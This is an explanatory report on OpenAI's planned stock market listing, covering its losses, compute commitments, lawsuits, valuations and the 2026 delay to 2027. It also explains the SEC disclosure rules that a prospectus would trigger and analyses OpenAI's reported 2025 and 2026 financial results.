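# Losses, compute commitments and lawsuits as obstacles to an OpenAI IPO in 2026

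## The January 2026 report and the plan to list

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 29 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange, for the fourth quarter of the year. Journalists covering the plan repeatedly cited the same obstacles. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, had promised to spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, and was fighting lawsuits. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, and by December the expected date was the first half of 2027.

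### OpenAI's corporate form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It later added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and in 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. Like an ordinary business, a public benefit corporation can issue shares, pay dividends and list on an exchange, but its charter names a public purpose that the directors have to balance against the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company and appoints its directors.

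The 2025 restructuring matters to an IPO because it gave OpenAI a conventional class of shares, which a company needs before it can sell stock to the public. Until then, OpenAI's investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares, as 赵 (Zhao) explained in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, following the Financial Times.

### Private rounds, valuations and public offerings

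A private company usually raises money in a funding round, selling new shares at a negotiated price to a small number of investors, such as venture funds, large technology companies or sovereign wealth funds. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares, even though a few investors paid the price for only some of them.

The valuation in a funding round can be stated with or without the new money. In OpenAI's March 2026 round, investors put in $122 billion. Zhao gives the valuation without that money as $730 billion, while IT Reseller's *Anthropic vor möglichem Börsengang erstmals mehr Wert als OpenAI* (2026) gives the "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, which adds the $122 billion. The new investors' share of the company is their investment divided by the post-money valuation, or about 14 per cent.

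The same subtraction helps explain the two valuations of OpenAI in the January articles. The company was valued at $500 billion and was trying to raise $100 billion or more at a valuation of $830 billion. heise online's *OpenAI Before the IPO* traces the lower figure to the previous autumn, when OpenAI set aside a pool of shares for its staff. If the higher figure included the new money, as such figures commonly do, then OpenAI valued its existing business at $730 billion in January and got exactly that valuation in March. The headline figure rose from $830 billion to $852 billion because investors put in more cash.

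An IPO also raises money by selling shares, but to a far wider set of buyers and under different rules. In the United States, the company must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The SEC reviews it for completeness and does not judge whether the shares are a good buy. A company may first submit a confidential draft, so that the SEC can raise questions before the public sees the filing. Investment banks then canvass large investors and help set a price. Once trading starts, the company's valuation changes daily with its share price, and it must publish results every quarter. Any fall in a listed company's share price is public, while a private company that dislikes the price on offer can postpone its round, often without outsiders hearing of it.

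### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The fullest account outside the Journal is PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks about listing in the fourth quarter. It had also hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as corporate business finance officer, with responsibility for investor relations. The hires are better evidence of a plan to list than the informal talks, which are not binding, because a company that hires someone to deal with shareholders probably expects to have many more of them.

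OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* reports that OpenAI was accelerating its plans as competition with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, intensified. OpenAI's executives had worried in private that Anthropic would list first, and Anthropic had told its financial partners that it was open to an IPO by the end of 2026. Anthropic was also recruiting. The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first* names Andrew Zloto and former Blackstone investor Kevin Chang as recruits.

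*A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, suggests why the order of listing might matter. People who wanted to bet on AI through the stock market had few companies to choose from whose whole business was AI. They could buy Nvidia, which makes the chips, or one of the newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Otherwise they had to buy Alphabet or Microsoft, whose businesses also include advertising and office software. The first laboratory to list might absorb most of the pent-up demand, especially among small investors. This is a journalist's conjecture about motive, though it fits what the Journal's sources described.

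OpenAI had not announced the fourth-quarter date. According to ACS's *OpenAI files for US public offering*, Reuters had reported in late 2025 that the company was working towards a valuation of up to $1 trillion and might list in the second half of 2026. A spokesperson replied at the time that an IPO was "not our focus", and the finance chief forecast a listing in 2027. The Journal's story lent weight to the earlier date, which had come from unnamed sources, and people who speak of a delay are measuring from that date.

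The Journal doubted that OpenAI could list by the end of the year. According to PYMNTS, it said an IPO by then would be hard for a company growing so fast while facing intense competition, from Google among others, in its core consumer business. This commercial concern is separate from the losses, compute commitments and lawsuits that came to dominate the discussion.

### Losses, data centres and lawsuits in the first coverage

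The coverage agreed that OpenAI was losing a lot of money. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both burning billions of dollars a year, and that OpenAI did not expect to break even until 2030, two years after Anthropic. Heise online wrote that OpenAI would use up more than $115 billion in cash by 2029. Nolan pointed out that unprofitable companies do go public, and that Amazon lost money for years after its 1997 IPO, but Amazon was not burning billions a year when it listed. She also cited the bank HSBC, which projected that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030 even if its revenue reached $213 billion. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAi, placement ready for the fourth quarter* observed that heavy losses had not yet cooled investors' enthusiasm. All of these figures were forecasts or estimates, and outsiders had no audited accounts to check them against until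 the Financial Times reported on some in June.

Three reports use the figure of $1.4 trillion for OpenAI's infrastructure spending but describe it differently. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had reportedly committed to spending that much on data centres by 2033. Heise online wrote of commitments of "up to" that amount over eight years. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) gives the figure as "more than" $1.4 trillion and describes the commitments as long-term obligations tied to the wider technology industry. None of the three separates what OpenAI would have to pay from what it could still cancel or postpone, a distinction worth hundreds of billions of dollars to a buyer of the shares. The scale still explains the alarm, since $1.4 trillion is roughly 22 times the total of about $64 billion that OpenAI had ever raised, by Nolan's count.

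The day before the Journal's story, the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had committed to spending more than a trillion dollars although it had not yet made a profit. She wanted assurances that it would not ask the government for a bailout if its revenue fell short.

The articles discussed two kinds of lawsuit. PYMNTS and Il Sole 24 Ore meant the case brought by Musk, who alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. He was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, more than a quarter of the $500 billion at which the same articles valued the company. Axios was less concerned with the money than with the trial, due that spring, which could force embarrassing disclosures while OpenAI was courting investors. Nolan did not mention Musk. She wrote about lawsuits over psychological harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users, and argued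 that a public company might have to tell investors more about such risks. Musk's case exposed shareholders to a single, very large claim, while lawsuits over harm to users could keep coming for as long as people used the product.

### Why list at all

OpenAI could raise money privately, and Nolan expected an IPO to add to the private round, not replace it. The obvious reason to list is to raise more cash, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* says, but the larger gain comes after the initial sale. A listed company has a standing market for its shares and can sell more of them year after year, which suits a business with eight years of data centres to pay for. The initial sale itself may not raise more than a private round. If OpenAI had sold a tenth of its shares at the $1 trillion valuation in the Reuters story, it would have collected $100 billion, less than it raised in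 March without listing.

Altman described another pressure to list on the Big Technology podcast in December. He said OpenAI needed a lot of capital and would at some point "break all shareholder limits", in heise online's rendering. His words seem to fit a legal threshold better than heise online's interpretation, which is that private sources of money were drying up. The March funding round is evidence against that interpretation, at least for the spring of 2026. US law requires a company of any significant size to report to the public much as a listed one does once a class of its shares has 2,000 investors on record, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or professional (shares that staff receive as pay are largely exempt). A company that keeps adding investors may therefore have to make these disclosures even if it does not list, which gives it less reason to stay private.

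Heise online estimates that OpenAI's employees held or stood to receive about 26 per cent of the company, which would be worth about $130 billion at a $500 billion valuation. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, and a listing would let employees turn theirs into cash. Nolan thought this prospect would keep staff from leaving and attract new ones before the IPO. She added that the attraction might fade afterwards, since later recruits would receive options whose value depended on the share price.

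Altman was not looking forward to running a public company. Asked whether he was, he answered "Zero percent", according to Heise online. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that he was excited "in some ways" and that in others it would be "really annoying", with an ellipsis where the "Zero percent" answer seems to have been. The Journal expected him to hand some of his duties to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product and business teams. The company was ambivalent too. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), its June announcement of the draft filing, OpenAI wrote that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company", and that the filing gave it the option to go public sooner.

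### From January to December 2026

- **March:** OpenAI completed the $122 billion private round, which, as Olson (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, valued it at $852 billion.
- **8 June:** OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 and had not decided when to list.
- **19 August:** The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).
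- **September:** Altman said that there would be no IPO in 2026, as the news agency report dpa-AFX's *IPO/OpenAI-Chef* (2026) records.
- **4 November:** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.
- **1 December:** The expected date was now the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

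## What a public offering would make OpenAI disclose

Early reports on OpenAI's losses, commitments and lawsuits relied on leaks, forecasts and court papers. A prospectus would replace much of that with audited accounts and statements for which the company is legally liable. It would still leave gaps, because each disclosure rule has its own threshold and exceptions. The public also would not see the prospectus until late in the IPO process.

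### From confidential draft to first trade

OpenAI announced its confidential draft in June because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Congress introduced confidential review for smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC's staff extended it to companies of every size in 2017 under *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). In return for confidential review, a company promises to publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the series of meetings where its executives present the shares to investors. The staff loosened other parts of the policy in March 2025 but kept the 15-day requirement, according to KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations*.

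A draft has to meet fewer requirements than the public filing. Nobody has to sign it, the auditors need not consent to the use of their report, and the company pays no fee yet, according to the SEC staff's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). The company may also leave out accounts for any period it reasonably believes the public filing will not need. Since March 2025, the first draft can also omit the names of the underwriters (the banks that buy the new shares and resell them to investors), according to the law firm Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025).

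The SEC's staff then read the whole draft and send comments, which virtually every IPO filing receives, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). The staff may ask for an explanation, a correction or more disclosure. The company replies to each comment by letter and amends the draft where necessary, which can lead to more questions. For OpenAI, likely subjects include the cost of paying employees in shares and the treatment of long contracts for computing capacity. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) warns that a review does not guarantee complete or accurate disclosure. The company and its advisers remain responsible for that.

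The public version of the registration statement has to be complete, with signatures, audit reports and exhibits. The earlier drafts are released with it, so readers can see what changed between the first and the last. During the road show, the banks collect orders from investors within a proposed price range. Once the company has resolved the SEC staff's comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. The company and its banks usually set the final price that evening, and trading begins the next day. The SEC publishes its correspondence with the company no earlier than 20 business days after the statement takes effect, so the first buyers decide without seeing what the staff questioned.

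### Losses: three years of audited results

Under current rules, OpenAI would have to publish audited income and cash flow statements for the last three years and balance sheets for the last two year-ends. An "emerging growth company" may provide only two years of results in its IPO, but OpenAI's revenue is far above the category's current limit of $1.235 billion a year.

Audited statements would show how much of the loss came from running the business, how much came from changes in the value of securities, and how much cash OpenAI spent. If OpenAI also presented an adjusted loss that left out some costs, it would have to give the official figure at least equal prominence and reconcile the two under Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a prospectus outside the financial statements.

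Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires a section called management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain why results changed from year to year. They must also describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect revenue or profit. If OpenAI's management knew that computing costs were set to rise faster than sales, it would have to disclose this, because readers might otherwise assume that last year's margin would hold.

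The SEC has proposed weakening these requirements. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, aiming to cut immaterial disclosure (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), proposed in May, would give every newly listed company, whatever its size, at least five years of lighter requirements. OpenAI would then need only two years of audited results and management's discussion, so a prospectus that included 2026 could leave out 2024, the last full year before the restructuring.

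The proposal would also postpone an outside check on OpenAI's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors before they reach the accounts. Large listed companies must have their auditor examine and report on management's assessment of those controls. If OpenAI listed in spring 2027, the auditor's first report would cover 2028 and appear in early 2029 under current rules, but the proposal could delay it until early 2033. OpenAI could also omit risk factors from its annual and quarterly reports in the meantime, but not from its IPO prospectus.

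The SEC argues that a longer transition would encourage companies to go public, and that companies whose investors want more disclosure can provide it voluntarily. Yet in the same document it justifies full disclosure for the largest companies by saying that their investors want it most and that they can best afford it. Both reasons apply to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars on its first day of trading. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal. He objects that it no longer ties lighter disclosure to the reasons that used to justify it, that a company was small or new (Georgiev 2026). OpenAI would at least be new, so his objection applies less to its first years on the market than to the smaller companies that would keep the lighter rules indefinitely.

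The May proposal was still pending in the autumn. If the SEC adopts it by the end of 2026, the new rules could apply as early as 2027, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen (*SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*, 2026). A company listing in the first half of 2027 therefore cannot be sure which rules it will face.

### Commitments: cash requirements, purchases and leases

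Under Item 303, management must also analyse the company's material cash requirements from known contracts and other obligations. It must specify the type of obligation, the period in which the cash is due and where the money will come from. It must cover the next 12 months separately from the longer term. OpenAI would therefore have to explain how long its cash would last and how much of its data-centre bill depended on raising more.

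Until 2021, larger companies had to list their contractual obligations in a table, by type and due date. The SEC dropped that requirement when it revised Item 303, so a company may now spread the same information over several paragraphs and refer the reader to the notes to the accounts. In those notes, two accounting rules matter most for OpenAI.

One disclosure in the notes to the financial statements concerns purchase obligations, such as take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer of computing capacity to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If a company cannot readily cancel such a contract, the contract has more than a year to run, and it helped the supplier finance the facilities, the notes must give the total fixed payments due and, where the company can determine them, the payments due in each of the next five years. This requirement would not cover an agreement that OpenAI could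 drop without a serious penalty, even if the company had announced a large sum for it.

A tenant records a lease as a liability only when the landlord makes the property available. If OpenAI signed a 15-year lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, for a data centre due to open in 2028, its 2026 balance sheet would show no liability for the $15 billion of rent. OpenAI would have to disclose the lease in the notes, because it already created significant obligations. Since most of OpenAI's data centres are still under construction, this note may matter more than the balance sheet.

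OpenAI might also have to publish the contracts themselves. Regulation S-K requires a company to file as exhibits any contracts on which its business substantially depends. The company may redact terms that are immaterial and that it normally keeps private, often including prices. Termination rights in a contract worth tens of billions of dollars are harder to call immaterial, and they show how much of the planned spending is a binding obligation. None of these rules would produce an official total to compare with the $1.4 trillion in the January coverage. Readers would have to calculate one from the notes, without counting the same data centre as both a lease and a purchase.

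### Lawsuits: the 10 per cent rule and the odds of losing

Item 103 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe its material pending lawsuits, apart from routine litigation. It must name the court and the main parties, and give the date the case began, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. Under the amended text reprinted by the legal publisher PLI, however, a company may omit a case that is mainly a claim for damages if the amount, excluding interest and costs, does not exceed 10 per cent of its current assets. Current assets are cash and whatever the company expects to turn into cash or use up within a year.

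OpenAI held roughly $25 billion of cash at the end of 2025. Counting that cash alone, it could leave a damages claim of up to $2.5 billion out of its disclosures. The actual threshold would be higher, because current assets also include unpaid customer bills and short-term investments, and it rises whenever the company raises money. If the whole $122 billion from the March round had arrived in cash and OpenAI had spent none of it, the threshold would have been about $14.7 billion. Musk's claim of up to $134 billion is roughly nine times that amount.

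It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to disclose claims over harm to users. Each claim may be far below the $2.5 billion threshold, but a company has to add together cases that raise largely the same legal or factual issues. A hundred similar suits for $30 million each would total $3 billion and pass the threshold. OpenAI might invoke a separate exception for negligence claims of a kind that its business ordinarily produces. It is debatable whether a chatbot company ordinarily faces claims of psychological harm, and the exception does not cover unusual cases anyway.

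The 10 per cent exception applies only where damages are the main demand, so OpenAI could have to disclose a suit that chiefly seeks to stop it from using certain training data, even if no sum is attached. Environmental cases brought by a government have a far lower threshold. Under the text in FindLaw's *(Item 103) Legal proceedings*, a company may set that threshold no higher than the lesser of $1 million and 1 per cent of current assets. The prospectus could therefore include a dispute with a state regulator over a data centre's emissions but omit a private claim for $2 billion.

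Leaving a case out under Item 103 does not settle the matter. Stern, Rugani and Fine (2021), in *Corporate Litigation Reporting Obligations*, also list management's discussion, risk factors and the accounting rules among the places where litigation may have to appear. The accounting rules look at the likelihood of a loss as well as its size, and sort possible losses, which they call loss contingencies, into three classes:

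| Likelihood of a loss | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Probable | Deduct the loss from profit if it can reasonably estimate the amount |
| Reasonably possible (more than remote, less than likely) | Describe the case and estimate the possible loss or range, or state that it cannot |
| Remote | Usually nothing |

When a loss is probable but the company can only estimate a range, it deducts its best estimate, or the bottom of the range if no figure is a better estimate than the others. The accounts can therefore include a small charge for a case that might cost far more. They can also omit an enormous claim that management and its lawyers consider hopeless, although Item 103 would still cover a claim that size. Companies often report that they cannot estimate a reasonably possible loss, partly because publishing a figure would help the other side in settlement talks. Investors would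 probably learn from a prospectus which cases OpenAI took seriously before they learned what those cases might cost.

### Risk factors and related parties

Item 105 requires a section on the material factors that make the shares speculative or risky. If it runs beyond 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The section can cover risks that the accounts cannot capture, such as a supplier failing to finish a data centre or a court ordering a change to the product. The company need not estimate how likely each risk is or how much it would cost. Because a warning also helps the company defend itself in court, lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. A company can still mislead readers by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

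Item 404 is more useful for tracing OpenAI's dealings with its backers. It covers transactions above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a close relative of either, or a holder of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares has a material interest. An IPO prospectus has to cover three years of these transactions. Microsoft is a large shareholder and a supplier of computing capacity, so the prospectus would have to describe its material transactions with OpenAI and give their value. The rule would also cover business between OpenAI and any company in which Altman had a material personal stake.

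The 5 per cent threshold matters because some of OpenAI's suppliers are also investors. At the March valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent of the company was worth about $43 billion. A chipmaker with ordinary voting shares and no board seat could have invested $40 billion in OpenAI and sold it $40 billion of chips without coming under Item 404. OpenAI might still have to file the supply contract as an exhibit, but the prospectus would not necessarily present the investment and the purchases as one relationship.

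This rule may change too. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. The SEC's November proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), lists Item 404 among the provisions it would amend. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing requirements remain in force until the SEC adopts a final rule. A higher threshold would hardly affect dealings with Microsoft, which run to billions, but would matter more for small transactions with executives and their families.

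### Liability for misstatements and forecasts

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it needed when it took effect. They do not have to prove intent or recklessness, as investors who sue for securities fraud usually do. The company has almost no defence once a court finds a material misstatement. Directors, underwriters and auditors can also be liable, but they may avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

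If OpenAI sold $100 billion of shares in its IPO and they fell by 30 per cent after a misstatement came to light, buyers in the offering could claim up to $30 billion under Section 11, less any part of the fall that the company proved had other causes. If OpenAI accurately reported that it was losing billions and the shares then collapsed, buyers would have no Section 11 claim on that ground.

Forecasts would carry more legal risk. A 1995 US law protects listed companies against many private lawsuits over projections that prove wrong, provided that they attached meaningful warnings or did not know the projection was false, but it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. An older SEC rule still gives some protection to forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and courts give weight to specific warnings. Most companies nevertheless leave projections out of an IPO prospectus,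 and OpenAI would have to consider carefully whether to repeat those it had shown to private investors, such as the expectation of breaking even in 2030.

Item 303 would still require OpenAI to discuss known trends and whether it could meet its cash needs, without the 1995 protection for forward-looking statements. Public investors would get firmer evidence than private ones about past losses, but perhaps less about when management expected the losses to end. That is a serious gap because OpenAI's valuation depends on profits several years away.

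The restrictions also apply before the prospectus comes out. A company may not offer its shares until it has filed a registration statement, and the SEC does not count a confidential draft as a filing. OpenAI could still publish a short notice of a planned offering and, under a 2019 rule, privately gauge interest from large institutions. But an executive who promoted the company's growth forecasts to the public might be making an illegal offer, which could lead the SEC to delay the IPO.

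### When the accounts go out of date

A company also cannot list using accounts that are too old. A first-time issuer whose financial year ends in December can use its third-quarter results until 45 days after the year-end. In 2027, a weekend and a public holiday extend that deadline to 16 February. After that date, OpenAI could not complete an IPO until it had audited results for the whole of 2026. To use its third-quarter results and start its road show on 4 February, it would have to publish the S-1 by 20 January.

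Audited 2026 accounts would be enough until about mid-May 2027, when OpenAI would have to add first-quarter results. A listing in the first half of 2027 would therefore probably include full-year 2026 figures, and a June listing would also show spending for the first three months of 2027. The SEC's May proposal would apply looser limits on the age of financial statements to newly listed companies, but those limits currently give the extra time after year-end to companies that expect a profit.

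### What the draft keeps out of sight

Six months after OpenAI announced its draft, the public could not see the accounts in it, the contract terms, management's view of the lawsuits or the questions from the SEC's staff. Outsiders also could not tell how many times the company had revised the draft. The 15-day rule applies only once the company schedules a road show, so postponing the listing also postpones disclosure. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, notes that the draft could stay confidential permanently if OpenAI dropped the offering.

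OpenAI's draft is less protected from disclosure than a small company's would be. A statute protects the drafts of emerging growth companies from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people ask federal agencies for documents. OpenAI has to rely on the general exemption for confidential commercial information. The SEC cautions that a public statement about an offering may affect whether it can withhold the draft, and OpenAI made such a statement in June. The exemption might still apply, since the announcement revealed nothing about the company's finances.

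## How to read OpenAI's losses

A week after OpenAI announced its confidential draft, some of the figures it would contain leaked. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from the audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times verified those figures. Zitron writes a technology industry newsletter and doubts that OpenAI can become profitable, but the figures are the company's own. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $38.53 billion. The Financial Times also reported a 2025 loss of about $8 billion, excluding non-cash costs.

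The operating loss is the most useful of the three for judging the business. The net loss includes changes in the value of securities, which have little to do with selling AI. The $8 billion figure omits staff pay and computing that OpenAI used.

### What OpenAI spent in 2025

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 |
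| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. For OpenAI that is mostly inference, the computing that produces answers for users. Research and development, which includes training new models, made up 56 per cent of all spending. Spending on sales and marketing grew fastest, to more than five times its 2024 level.

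OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its costs, so its operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025. *OpenAI's financials have leaked* (Edwards, 2026) reports these losses as the amount OpenAI spent to earn a dollar, which makes the company look more efficient than it was. It spent $3.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025.

OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft, about half of the $34 billion. Of this, $10.59 billion was under research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. Another $6.05 billion was under cost of revenue, about 80 per cent of that line. At the end of the year OpenAI still owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion. OpenAI's margins therefore depend heavily on the prices it negotiates with Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder.

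Microsoft also paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, and SoftBank, another big investor, paid it $867 million. If all of that counted as revenue, these two investors supplied about 9 per cent of OpenAI's sales.

### Why the net loss was so much larger

Zitron reports a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of securities, but the net loss exceeded the operating loss by only $17.61 billion because two other items offset part of the charge.

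| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Plus the charge on convertible interests and warrants | 41.55 |
| Minus interest and other items (found by subtraction) | 2.12 |
| Total net loss | 60.35 |
| Minus losses allocated to noncontrolling members | 17.87 |
| Minus losses allocated to redeemable noncontrolling interests | 3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

OpenAI recorded the charge because its valuation rose. US accounting rules treated the convertible interests that investors held before the restructuring as liabilities, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times report. If an investor paid $1 billion for an interest and OpenAI's valuation then doubled, the interest would be worth roughly $2 billion. OpenAI would record an extra liability of $1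 billion and a loss of the same size, without paying anyone.

The largest offset, $21.82 billion, is the share of the loss assigned to noncontrolling interests, which are outsiders' stakes in subsidiaries. A parent company reports all the losses of a subsidiary it controls, even if outsiders own part of it, and then divides the result between its own owners and those outsiders. Other owners bear these costs, although Zitron describes this step as removing them. capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, also points to the accounting choices behind the headline loss. Because the restructuring changed ownership, the 2025 split is a poor guide to how much of a future loss IPO investors would bear. The total net loss of $60.35 billion and the attributable loss of $38.53 billion are both correct, but neither measures the cost of running OpenAI.

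The Energy Mag puts the charge at roughly $30 billion, while Zitron puts it at $41.55 billion. Zitron's figure also covers warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and this may account for some of the gap. Neither publication reconciles the two figures. The Energy Mag says the charge was not expected to recur after the restructuring, but OpenAI had a similar one in the first quarter of 2026. Its net loss that quarter was more than $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion came from revaluing investors' rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. A prospectus would have to show which securities caused the $12.4 billion loss and whether they would still exist after an IPO.

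Besides this charge, the $8 billion figure excludes pay in shares and the computing credits that OpenAI had from Microsoft. Share pay, the credits and any other non-cash items make up about $13 billion of the operating loss. They are still real costs. Pay in shares reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, and once OpenAI uses up a computing credit, it has to buy the same service with cash.

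OpenAI appears to have far exceeded its 2025 spending forecast, probably because the forecast also left out non-cash costs. According to Fortune (2025), documents that OpenAI showed investors that summer projected spending of about $22 billion for the year, revenue of $13 billion and a loss of $9 billion. Revenue matched the projection, but the accounts show spending of $34 billion. Without the $13 billion of non-cash costs, spending was $21 billion, close to the forecast. If the forecast did exclude those costs, OpenAI kept to its cash plan, and investors who took the $9 billion for the whole loss underestimated the operating loss by more than half.

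### Three quarters of 2026

The figures for 2026 are less reliable because they come from press reports of unaudited documents and conversations with investors. They also mix ordinary operating losses with adjusted ones, which exclude stock compensation and perhaps other items.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
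| Adjusted operating margin | -122% | -150% | -109% |
| Pay in shares | 2.3 | about 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 | about 13.5 |
| Operating margin | -163% | -184% | about -135% |

The first-quarter margin comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Zitron converted it into a loss of $6.95 billion. Adding the $2.3 billion of share-based pay gives almost the reported operating loss of $9.3 billion, which suggests share-based pay made up nearly all of the adjustment. For the second quarter, CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives an operating loss of $12.3 billion including share-based pay. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the adjusted losses for the second and third quarters.

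OpenAI's margin improved from -150 per cent in the second quarter to -109 per cent in the third, even though its loss grew. Its costs before share-based pay, calculated as revenue plus the adjusted loss, rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so the loss widened by $0.8 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs. The margin improved because this was far below the second-quarter average of $2.51 in costs per dollar of revenue. For the loss to shrink, each extra dollar of revenue would have to come with less than a dollar of extra costs.

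It was still a marked improvement on the spring. Between the first and second quarters, costs had risen by almost the same amount, about $4.1 billion, while revenue had risen by only $1 billion.

Stock-based compensation rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which again relies on the Journal's reporting. Adding it back gives an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Operating losses for the first nine months of 2026 total about $35 billion, compared with $21 billion for all of 2025.

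OpenAI's loss rose between the second and third quarters, whether or not share pay is counted. The second quarter's $12.3 billion includes share pay but the third quarter's $10.9 billion does not, so comparing the two wrongly suggests that the loss fell. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, calls the $10.9 billion simply "operating losses", although it excludes share pay.

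Most of the extra revenue came from companies. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that enterprise sales doubled from one quarter to the next and had reached about half of total revenue. If that half applies to the whole quarter, enterprise revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the recovery to new models, AI agents that automate work, and aggressive price cuts. The price cuts make it harder to tell how much profit the new customers will bring.

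### How much cash OpenAI uses

Cash burn is the cash a company uses up in a period. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion and had an operating loss of $9.3 billion. Share pay explains $2.3 billion of the difference. The remaining $3.3 billion may reflect computing credits, unpaid bills or customers' advance payments, but the reports do not break it down. Cash burn can also exceed the loss, because a company pays for data-centre equipment at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

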